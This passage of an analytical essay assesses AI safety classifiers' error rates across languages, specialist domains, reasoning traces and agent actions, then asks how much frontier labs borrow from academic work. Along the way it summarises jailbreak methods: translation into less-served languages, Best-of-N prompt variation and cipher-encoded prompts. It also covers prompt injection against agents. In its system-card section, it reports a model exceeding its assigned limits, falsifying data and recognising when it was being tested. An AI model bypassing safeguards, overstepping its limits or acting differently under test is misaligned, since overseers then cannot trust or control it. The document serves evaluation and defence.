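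|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Fall | Unchanged | Little change |
| Risk compensation | Unchanged | Wider or riskier | Fewer, but perhaps more in total because of the new tasks |
| More productive safety work | Rise | Unchanged | Fewer |

Suppose 60% of the companies that are offered help install the classifier, compared with 20% of the others, and that companies in the first group spend, on average, two fewer staff hours a month on safety. The offer led an additional 40% of companies to install the classifier, so installing it cut safety work at those companies by an estimated five hours a month on average (2 ÷ 0.4).

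The study would have to be large. If monthly hours typically vary by about 20 between companies, a two-hour difference could easily be due to chance with 200 companies in each group, and would be just about detectable with 800. Using each company's earlier hours as a baseline would reduce the number needed. A host such as Cloudflare or DeepInfra might have enough small customers to recruit from.

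Researchers could also test whether false confidence causes the harm. They would run the classifier on a sample of each company's messages to see how many harmful answers it missed. They would then share these figures with a randomly chosen half of the companies that had been offered help. If the informed companies kept up their own checks while the other half cut back, laboratories could prevent much of the damage by making it easy for users to measure a classifier's errors on their own products.

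## When a safety classifier does not fit the model or the setting

A small company that measures a safety classifier's errors on its own product may get much worse results than the maker published. This can happen when users write in another language or ask about a specialist subject, or when the product generates a kind of text that the maker never tested.

### From error rates to numbers of answers

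In Meta's own test of models' English answers, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones. In French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, it caught an average of 43% and wrongly flagged an average of 3%.

| | English | The seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 6,900 | 4,300 |
| Harmful answers missed | 3,100 | 5,700 |
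| Harmless answers wrongly flagged | 108,900 | 29,700 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6% | 13% |

In English, only about one flag in 17 is correct. Spending a minute on each flagged answer would take 1,930 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person, so a small company would probably have to block flagged answers automatically. In the other languages, the company would block far fewer harmless answers but miss more than half of the harmful ones, so it could try a lower threshold there.

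Misses and wrong flags both lower a classifier's F1 score:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + misses + wrong flags)

In the English example, the F1 score is 13,800 ÷ 125,800, or 11%. If half of the million answers were harmful, the same classifier with the same error rates would score 77%, and a program that flagged everything would score 67%. A deployer therefore can't assume that a high F1 score on a test full of harmful examples will carry over to a product where harm is rare.

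Newer classifiers such as YuFeng-XGuard have higher F1 scores than Llama Guard 4, but a higher score doesn't always mean fewer wrong flags. When Wu and colleagues tested YuFeng-XGuard on models' answers, it missed 10.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if 1% of a million answers were harmful, the classifier would miss 1,060 of them and wrongly flag about 146,500 harmless ones. Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on different examples, so the comparison between the two classifiers is rough. Still, a company that switched classifiers to catch more harm might also block more harmless answers.

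### Languages

Meta trained Llama Guard 4 for the seven languages in its test, so the test doesn't show how well the classifier works in languages it wasn't trained for, such as Chinese. Of the 18 classifiers that Wu and colleagues tested, 17 had higher F1 scores on Chinese prompts than on English ones. The exception was Llama Guard 4, which scored 69.1 in English and 57.4 in Chinese. The Chinese prompts weren't translations of the English ones and may have been easier, which would make its lower score more striking.

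However, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, which doesn't officially cover Chinese either, scored about 73 in both languages. A developer can't tell from a list of supported languages how well a classifier will do, and a newer version can be worse than an older one.

For many languages, nobody has published a safety test. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, describe what they believe is the first safety test set for Albanian, which has about 7.5 million speakers. The set contains 2,951 short prompts, written in Albanian rather than translated from English, in 11 categories such as self-harm and dangerous health advice. They report no results for any classifier, so the paper does not show whether classifiers fail in Albanian.

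A company in Tirana could make only limited use of the set. Its terms allow only non-commercial research, and its prompts leave out dialect and slang. Every prompt also belongs to a harm category, so the set can measure a classifier's recall but not how often it blocks harmless questions.

A 2023 experiment cited by Zaghouani and colleagues provides some indirect evidence of a problem. Translating harmful requests into less-served languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time. The experiment tested a chatbot's refusals, not a separate classifier, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But anyone with a translation program can try the same method on a classifier, so weak coverage of Albanian can matter even when users don't speak it.

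### Technical language

Choi and colleagues built ExpGuard to catch technical questions such as how to prepare and give a nutrient enema using solutions made for intravenous feeding. This question is polite and contains no alarming words, but following instructions for the procedure could cause an infection or injury.

Choi and colleagues had experts in finance, medicine and law label 2,275 test examples. Their classifier, ExpGuard, did better than Ai2's WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on answers. ExpGuard had an advantage because its specialist training examples came from the same process as the test. It also remained competitive on eight general tests, so learning technical language doesn't seem to have weakened its general performance much.

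Specialist labels can be debatable too. In the ExpGuard data, a question about risk-free "arbitrage betting" (betting with several bookmakers whose odds differ) is labeled harmful, though according to the attached explanation the practice isn't always illegal. A company that gives betting advice might want to allow the question. A low score on somebody else's specialist test may therefore mean that the test, rather than the classifier, is a bad fit for the product.

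### Rules that are not on the hazard list

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers against more than 1,000 rules taken from over 150 documents, including laws, professional codes and the policies of social networks. (Its test set is unrelated to the PolyGuard classifier.) Kang and colleagues used language models with weak safeguards to write examples that broke each rule, then generated compliant examples on the same subjects.

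They ran 19 classifiers on the results. The table gives F1 and then recall, both out of 100, for two versions of Llama Guard and the 3-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite Guardian.

| Source of the rules | Llama Guard 4 | Llama Guard 2 | Granite Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 83.5 / 75.9 | 88.0 / 86.2 | 85.0 / 90.0 |
| Social media messaging | 62.1 / 54.8 | 49.7 / 36.3 | 71.1 / 81.6 |
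| Finance | 58.5 / 60.6 | 64.6 / 82.8 | 90.4 / 86.0 |
| Education | 33.5 / 23.1 | 44.7 / 31.4 | 80.0 / 84.4 |
| EU privacy law (GDPR) | 6.0 / 3.4 | 64.4 / 60.2 | 78.2 / 87.8 |
| EU AI Act | 5.3 / 3.8 | 47.8 / 53.4 | 67.9 / 79.3 |

Llama Guard 4 caught three quarters of the cybersecurity violations but only about one in 26 violations of the AI Act. Its hazard list is probably part of the reason. For instance, a request for a system that ranks citizens by their social behaviour could break the Act, but it doesn't clearly belong to any of the list's 14 categories.

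The list can't be the whole explanation, because privacy is one of its 14 categories and Llama Guard 4 still caught almost none of the privacy violations. Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of them, perhaps partly by flagging more content overall. Wu and colleagues found that it wrongly flagged harmless content much more often than it missed harmful content.

Granite Guardian would have given a bank a reasonably good filter for financial rules without any adaptation, whereas Llama Guard 4 would have missed about 40% of the violations. Choosing a suitable classifier can therefore save a good deal of work. But language models wrote the test examples, and real customers may break the rules in less obvious ways.

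*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test. It collected publicly reported failures of AI products and checked whether leading classifiers and moderation systems would have prevented them. It found "a significant gap" in protection. Misinformation was the most common hazard, and reputational damage was the most common harm to the businesses involved.

Most safety classifiers are poorly suited to catching misinformation. Llama Guard 4's list of hazards covers falsehoods in only a few cases, such as defamation, elections and claims that something dangerous is safe. If a shop's chatbot invents a refund policy, a classifier that reads only the conversation cannot check it against the real one. The shop needs a program that can look up the policy.

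The incidents in RealHarm probably make classifiers look somewhat worse than they are. When a classifier stops a bad answer, there is usually no incident to report, so public reports mostly contain failures that classifiers missed or that happened where none was in use. Le Jeune and colleagues' finding is good evidence that classifiers leave serious gaps, but it can't show what share of all harm they prevent.

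### Hidden reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Wu and colleagues describe a model that was asked how to hide mace from airport security. Its final answer was a refusal, but its reasoning had already included ways to do it.

To test classifiers on such cases, the researchers collected 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer from four models, two of them altered to remove their refusals. The 18 classifiers had an average F1 score of 75.8 on prompts, 70.5 on final answers and 66.3 on reasoning. Because 46% of the reasoning texts were harmful, flagging all of them would have scored 63, only slightly below the classifiers' average.

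WildGuard scored 86.4 on prompts but only 59.6 on reasoning, while YuFeng-XGuard scored 88.3 on prompts and 84.3 on reasoning. A company that picked WildGuard for its good results on prompts would therefore have a poor filter for reasoning. The company needs a filter for reasoning if it displays the reasoning or if another program acts on it, but may not need one if it hides the reasoning from users.

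Even YuFeng-XGuard had an F1 score of only 35.2 on answers to prompts that users had disguised with a simple code, such as one that replaces each letter with another. A deployer could reduce this risk by decoding common codes before running the classifier, but users can invent new codes.

### Agents' actions

A classifier trained on offensive text may well pass a harmful instruction to an agent if the wording is ordinary. For example, someone could tell a clinic's booking agent to email the client list to an outside address, and the request would contain no violence or hatred.

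Researchers at the Chinese company Ant Group tested ten existing classifiers on this kind of threat in *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026). Their main test contains 63,431 requests in 133 languages, including attempts to steal passwords or make an agent delete files. Llama Guard 3 caught 52.5% of the harmful requests, and 95% of the requests it flagged were harmful.

On another 3,435 requests, which Ant Group adapted from five public collections, Llama Guard 3's recall rose to 87%, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about half of the harmless requests. Its F1 score was 82.3, while flagging every request would have scored about 81 because two thirds of them were harmful. Llama Guard 3 therefore barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones in this test, after missing many harmful requests in the first.

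Ant Group's own classifier is also limited because it classifies each message separately. It could miss a plan in which an agent copies a file, renames it and sends it out, because each step looks harmless on its own. The classifier covers eight of the 17 threats on a standard list for AI agents, by the company's count.

### Users with different needs

A filter can also be a poor fit for a product's users even if it can process their language and subject matter. For example, it might flag a pet owner's question about how to kill fleas.

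Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* (2026) compares classifiers with such differences in mind. The company carried out the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers in it, but says that it did the analysis independently. It used 7,232 prompts from three public sets:

- WildGuardTest has 1,699 usable prompts, some written by people and some by models.
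- ToxicChat has 5,083 prompts that people sent to a public chatbot, about 7% of them toxic.
- XSTest has 450 prompts, of which 250 are harmless but contain words that often appear in dangerous requests.

The headline result is the average of the three F1 scores, weighted equally, so one XSTest prompt counts about 11 times as much as one ToxicChat prompt. This suits a company that worries about blocking harmless questions, such as how to kill fleas, but the ranking might change for a company whose users write like those in ToxicChat. The prompts are public, so a company can recalculate the average with its own weights.

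The comparison also did not test the classifiers on models' answers, although a harmless question can produce a dangerous answer. For classifiers that need a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, Artificial Analysis supplied one broad policy of its own, so a company with a policy written for its own product could get quite different results.

Artificial Analysis recommends choosing a classifier based on which mistake is worse, missing harmful content or flagging harmless content. A social network may accept a few misses to avoid annoying people, while a clinical tool may need to accept more false flags. For high-stakes products, Artificial Analysis advises looking at recall for the harms in the product's field before the overall score.

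In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) argue that any attempt to let less harm through must make a product less useful, slower, or more likely to block harmless content. They work at Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the filters they compared. They are right about a single classifier whose owner only moves the threshold, but a better classifier can reduce both kinds of error. By Meta's figures, Llama Guard 4 caught four percentage points more of the harmful English answers than Llama Guard 3 and wrongly flagged three points fewer of the harmless ones. It is also a larger model, so some of the improvement may require more computing.

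### What adaptation restores

Meta, which makes Llama Guard, says that "there is no one-size-fits-all guardrail." It advises developers to filter according to their own content guidelines, use and audience, and to combine its tools with others, so installing Llama Guard without adapting it goes against Meta's advice.

New category descriptions and a few examples improved the first Llama Guard only slightly. Ant Group went further with Llama Guard 3, adding small networks called classification heads, each trained to score one kind of threat. The heads take as input a long list of numbers that Llama Guard 3 produces to summarise each message.

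Llama Guard 3's own weights stay frozen during this training, so the original classifier works as before. The heads are tiny and add little delay. In Ant Group's smallest model, going from five heads to 50,000 raised the time per message from 45 to 54 milliseconds.

According to Help Net Security's news article *SingGuard-NSFA*, the heads raised Llama Guard 3's F1 score by 17.6 points on the main set of requests, and by less than ten points on models' answers and on requests from public collections. Adding 17.6 to the original 67.7 gives about 85.3, which fits Ant Group's statement that the adapted Llama Guard beat all ten existing classifiers, since the best of them scored 84.8.

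Adaptation therefore closed about three fifths of the gap between Llama Guard and Ant Group's largest model, which scored 96.4 using heads of the same kind. Even the smallest Ant Group model, a tenth of the size of Llama Guard 3, scored 94.1. A company that is free to choose might do better to replace Llama Guard than to adapt it.

These results probably overstate how well Ant Group's models and the heads perform. The company built its training and test examples by similar methods, although it used different instructions for each set and removed near-duplicates. On the requests from public collections, its largest model's lead over the best competitor shrank from about 12 points to under seven.

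Smaller developers would also have to find the training examples. Ant Group used 74 open models to generate its data. A ten-person company could hardly match that, although covering one narrow risk would need far less data. A more basic limit is that a head can only use information already in the classifier's summary of the text. If Llama Guard never learned the safe dose of a painkiller for cats, a new head can't supply it. A table of maximum doses would be cheaper and more reliable for that job.

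### When a poor filter is better than none

If a company installs a filter and changes nothing else, even a filter with low recall prevents some harm. One that catches 43% of harmful answers lets the other 57% reach users. But the company may respond to having the filter by taking more risks. If those risks multiply the number of harmful answers before filtering by k, and the filter's recall is r, users see k × (1 − r) times as many harmful answers as they did without the filter, so they are better off only if k is less than 1 ÷ (1 − r).

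| Llama Guard 4's recall | Test | Increase in harmful answers that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | Meta's test in English | 3.2 times |
| 43% | Meta's test in seven other languages | 1.8 times |
| 3.8% | Violations of the EU AI Act | 1.04 times |

With the English figure, the company would have to become very careless before its users were worse off, but with the AI Act figure, a 4% increase in violations would be enough. False confidence is therefore most dangerous where a filter fits worst, and a company that has never tested its filter won't know which row applies to it.

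Wrong flags can also make a filter worse than having no filter. If a cat has eaten a lily and the filter blocks the assistant's advice to go to a vet at once, the delay could kill the cat. The veterinary company could avoid much of this harm by replacing each blocked answer with the clinic's emergency number. A poor filter does little harm if a wrong flag leads to a useful fallback and nobody drops other checks because of the filter.

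The veterinary company would be wrong to treat a lack of flags as evidence of safety. A month without a flagged overdose could mean that the assistant recommended none, or that Llama Guard can't detect them. To find out, a vet could write 50 answers that recommend dangerous doses and run them through the filter. If it flagged none of them, it would probably catch fewer than about 6% of such answers, and the company would know that it needed another safeguard.

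The company should be equally careful about what it tells the clinics. "Protected by Llama Guard" is true as soon as the filter is running, but a vet may take it to mean that somebody has checked the medical advice. The company would be more honest if it listed the harms and languages it has tested and said plainly that the filter doesn't check doses.

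## What frontier laboratories take from academic and open-source groups

Many of the public test sets that a small company can use to compare filters come from universities and non-profits. Frontier laboratories use these test sets too, along with training methods and testing software that others paid for. How much the laboratories take from others is relevant to the exploitation view, which holds that they pay for what everyone else takes.

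### A training method from Stanford

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Hugging Face used in its reproduction of constitutional training, comes from Stanford University. Before DPO, training a model on people's preferences usually took three stages, much as in Anthropic's original recipe: fine-tuning, training a preference model (also called a reward model), and reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage included a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. It usually used PPO, which needed a lot of computing power and was often unstable.

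Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the second and third stages with a single one. They began with a known result about the third stage. The model that best meets its objective gives an answer y to a question x this probability:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

Here π_ref is the starting model, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives the reward:

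r(x,y) = β·log[π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)] + β·log Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to calculate. But in the standard model of preferences, only the difference between two answers' rewards matters. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels out. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, this leaves a loss that training can reduce directly:

loss = −log σ(β·log[π(w|x) ÷ π_ref(w|x)] − β·log[π(l|x) ÷ π_ref(l|x)])

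The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. When training begins, the model is identical to a frozen copy of itself, so σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training then makes the preferred answer four times as likely and the rejected one a quarter as likely, with β at 0.5, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. The developer needs only the model, the frozen copy and a file of paired answers.

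In one test, GPT-4 compared summaries of Reddit posts by models trained with DPO and PPO against summaries written by people. It preferred the DPO summaries about 61% of the time and the PPO summaries about 57%. Rafailov and colleagues tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, so their results didn't show whether the method worked on much larger ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's use of DPO on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Meta found that DPO needed less computing than PPO and gave better results.

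The Stanford work received funding from the university, the US Office of Naval Research and others. Meta therefore got a cheaper way to train its models without commissioning the research, much as a start-up gets a classifier from Meta. But Rafailov and colleagues had also used laboratories' work. Their dialogue experiment relied on the 170,000 conversations in Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and they used GPT-4 for most of the judging.

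### HarmBench and a test of dangerous knowledge

Researchers at the University of Illinois, the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Microsoft built HarmBench because red-teaming results were hard to compare. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found that changing only how much text the tested model was allowed to write could change an attack's measured success rate by up to 30%.

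HarmBench fixes that length at 512 tokens and supplies 510 harmful behaviours for attacks to try to elicit. A classifier then decides whether each answer attempts the behaviour. If a model agrees to write a program that secretly records someone's typing, the attack counts as a success even if the program doesn't work, because the test measures willingness rather than skill.

The 100 "contextual" behaviours come with background material, such as a profile of a voter whom the model must persuade that an election was rigged. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on Google looking for the equivalent of 20 of these requests and found none, but found about half of those from two older test sets. A model that complies with the contextual requests therefore gives help that a search engine wouldn't.

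Anthropic researchers contributed to *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which used 159 HarmBench behaviours to test models from several laboratories. Trying up to 10,000 random variations of each prompt succeeded for 78% of the behaviours on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The free test helped Anthropic find a weakness in its own model, although Anthropic could presumably have written 159 harmful requests itself. HarmBench's classifier saved more work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the classifier's agreement with human judges as comparable to GPT-4's.

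Mazeika and colleagues also used HarmBench to develop a defence. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on a pool of attacks that a program kept updating as the model improved. Attacks of that kind then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The defence helped less against attacks that worked differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the company's most capable public model against an automated attacker and testing it with prompts from attackers not used in training. The approach is similar, but training models against attacks predates both projects, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI borrowed the idea from HarmBench.

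HarmBench also contains a good deal of the laboratories' work. Mazeika and colleagues decided what counted as harmful by having GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the start-up Inflection AI. They made the classifier by fine-tuning Llama 2. When one of these laboratories runs HarmBench, it is partly testing its model against its own rules.

The Center for AI Safety, which relies largely on donations, also led a project on dangerous knowledge in AI models. Laboratories were already testing for such knowledge, but they kept their tests private, so other researchers could not use them to develop defences. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) therefore published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The questions cost more than $200,000, or about $48 each. At least two experts from different organisations checked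 each one, and the team removed anything sensitive or covered by export controls.

The questions test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, without including the most dangerous facts. Each has four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing should score about 25%. A model that scores 40% may know the answer to only a fifth of the questions and be guessing the rest, since guessing correctly on a quarter of the remaining 80% would add another 20 points. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model probably can't help much with an attack. They don't treat a high score as proof of danger, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

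xAI published its results on these questions in the model card for Grok 4 (2025), so here a frontier laboratory used an outside test to assess its own model's most serious risks. It had given some help, since one of the test's many contributors worked at xAI. The laboratory also relies on the Center for AI Safety for MASK, the test of lying that sets one of xAI's limits for deployment.

### Inspect and the test inside Petri

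The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. A complete test in Inspect, called a task, combines a set of questions with a solver and a scorer.

The veterinary company could write a task to check its assistant. One question might be how much paracetamol to give a limping cat, with a reference answer saying that the drug is poisonous to cats and the owner should phone a vet. The solver controls how the assistant arrives at its answer. A simple solver sends only the question, while a more elaborate one might first add the company's instructions, then ask the assistant to criticise its answer and try again. For an agent, the solver can supply tools and let the model take many steps in a sealed-off environment. The scorer compares the result with the reference answer, either by looking for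 particular words or by having a second model judge it.

Because the parts are separate, a tester can change one and keep the others. Suppose the assistant gets 80 of 100 questions right with the simple solver and 92 when the solver adds the company's instructions. The questions and the scorer haven't changed, so the instructions probably made the difference. A laboratory can use the same method to measure how much more dangerous a model becomes with better tools.

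Anthropic built Petri on Inspect. The tester's scenario serves as the question, the auditor's conversation with the model is the solver, and the judge that reads the transcript is the scorer. A small developer that downloads Petri is therefore using work funded by British taxpayers as well as Anthropic's. The laboratories also contribute to Inspect, and the public collection of tests written for it includes several from Google DeepMind.

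AgentDojo, a test from the Swiss university ETH Zurich, shows that it can be hard to say who is borrowing from whom. It checks whether an agent that reads someone's email or handles their bank account will obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a message. In 2025, researchers at Google and ETH Zurich used it to test CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted text from controlling what an agent does. Two of AgentDojo's creators were on the CaMeL team, so the academics also got to develop their ideas with Google.

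### Who was first to filter training data

Data filtering is a weaker example of laboratories taking from others. In 2025, a group that included EleutherAI and the UK institute tested removing documents about dangerous biology from training data. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filter also removed many harmless documents, which might matter more to a company selling a model to biologists.

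But OpenAI was already filtering some of its training data, and said it had reused filters from GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, for gpt-oss. Researchers at Cohere, a smaller developer, had published a filtering method in 2021. The academic group's main contribution was to train comparable models with and without filtering, measure the difference and publish the details. Laboratories can use that evidence, but they didn't need the group for the idea of filtering.

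### Outside tests in two system cards

Laboratories' reports on their newest models, usually called system cards, show roughly how much of the testing comes from outside. The count below includes each set of tests with its own results once, and treats it as outside work if another organisation built or ran it.

| System card | What the count covers | Laboratory's own | Outside | Maker not stated |
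|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | The first 11 sets of tests after the overview | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Six cybersecurity tests in the summary | 0 | 1 | 5 |

OpenAI's ten sets cover subjects such as self-harm, teenagers and attempts to bypass the model's refusals. Most of the everyday safety tests use difficult examples from real conversations, which no university has. The outside test comes from Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing. One of its founders, Andy Zou, helped create HarmBench. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so a test counted here as outside isn't always independent of OpenAI.

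The UK AI Security Institute ran the one Anthropic test that is clearly external, a set of simulated attacks on computer networks. Two others, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, seem from their names to use outside material. OSS-Fuzz is Google's free service for finding faults in open-source software, and Firefox is Mozilla's browser. Both tests depend on software that other organisations have made public, whoever wrote the tests themselves.

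These are small samples from two cards, and the Anthropic one covers a single subject, but they suggest that a leading laboratory now does most of its routine safety testing with its own material. That makes sense, because a public test becomes less informative as developers train on it. System cards are also a poor source of information about borrowed methods and software, because a list of tests would not include DPO, for example, however much a laboratory had used it.

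Laboratories still need outsiders to give an independent second opinion. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that findings from METR's external testing were consistent with one of its own risk assessments. Other results were less favourable. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that the UK institute found the model sometimes carried out simulated attacks outside its assigned task, even when its instructions made the limits explicit. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data much less often than its predecessor but was much more likely to recognise that it was being tested. OpenAI could have run similar tests itself, but customers would have less reason to trust a good result.

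### What the laboratories give in return

Laboratories pay for some of the outside research they use. In 2023, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for work on controlling very capable AI. The same year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research. Ten million dollars would pay for about 50 tests that each cost as much as the dangerous-knowledge questions. Several laboratories also give researchers free use of their models.

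Academics could hardly do this research without models they can't afford to train. Choi and colleagues, for instance, used models from four companies to write and label ExpGuard's specialist questions. A university could pay experts to do this by hand, but would get far fewer examples for the same money.

Researchers also move between the two sides. Eric Mitchell, one of the three lead researchers on DPO, later joined OpenAI. A laboratory that hires such a researcher benefits from training that was mostly paid for by the university and its funders. Companies also contribute staff time to outside research. Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral helped write the research agenda of François and colleagues, and Mozilla and Columbia University paid for the associated meeting.

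This support makes it hard to describe the laboratories as only taking from universities, but it can also make researchers less independent. A researcher who hopes for another grant or free access next year may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the laboratory, and a laboratory can choose to support research that suits it.

### Testing without permission

Researchers who red-team a model without the laboratory's approval may breach its terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid people to bypass its safety measures, which is what red-teamers try to do. Choi and colleagues bypassed GPT-4o's refusals to build a better filter, but a company could treat the same act as a breach and close their account.

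Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, argued that fear of losing an account or being sued discourages useful research. They asked companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow normal rules for reporting faults, and to protect those researchers from account suspension. They thought companies' own access programmes were no substitute, because the companies choose who takes part.

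American law offers researchers little protection. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from the ban on bypassing digital locks so they could study bias and other faults in AI systems. In 2024, the office recommended against the exemption, largely because it thought the obstacles to this research came from the companies' terms and control of their services, which an exemption wouldn't change.

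Companies do have reasons for these rules. A criminal who has tricked a model into explaining how to make a poison can claim to be a researcher, and the company can't easily tell from the messages alone whether that is true. Promising protection only to people who register beforehand and report what they find would deal with much of this problem, but it would leave out researchers who want to test a product without the company knowing.

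Open-weight developers can't obstruct testing by suspending researchers' accounts, because researchers run the models on their own machines. HarmBench's first comparison covered 33 models, 24 of them open, which is further evidence that releasing weights can itself contribute to safety research.

### When a third party pays

Funding from universities, governments and charities can reduce the amount of safety work that the exploitation view expects large developers to supply. In the original two-developer example, the large developer supplies all 10 units of safety work and gets 83% of the benefit. If public money pays for 4 units, the large developer still wants a total of 10, so it supplies the other 6, and the small developer still supplies none.

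The large developer now pays 60% of the cost and gets 83% of the two developers' benefit. By Olson and Zeckhauser's definition, the small developer is no longer exploiting the large one. The result changes at about 1.7 units of public work, where the large developer's share of the cost falls to 83%, the same as its share of the benefit. Nobody knows how much of real safety work the public pays for, so the example can't show whether the laboratories are above or below that point.

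The answer also depends on whose benefit counts. If the public values safety at 8·ln(G), the large developer receives half of the total benefit but pays 60% of the cost, so it is overburdened again. The public would receive 40% of the benefit for 40% of the cost.

The small developer pays nothing in any of these versions, so a defender of the exploitation view can still say that it should contribute. But it is harder to argue that the small developer exploits the laboratory when part of what the developer takes came from a Stanford research grant or the British government. Those funders generally want as many people as possible to use the results, and the veterinary company met every condition of theirs that Meta met.

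Academic and open-source groups could also accuse frontier laboratories of exploiting them. A laboratory gives something back when it uses public tests and publishes its results, or when it releases conversations or a classifier for others to build on. A laboratory that uses outsiders' methods but whose terms keep them from checking its models has less excuse for not giving back than a start-up that merely has no time to write a paper. Letting them check would require very little of it.
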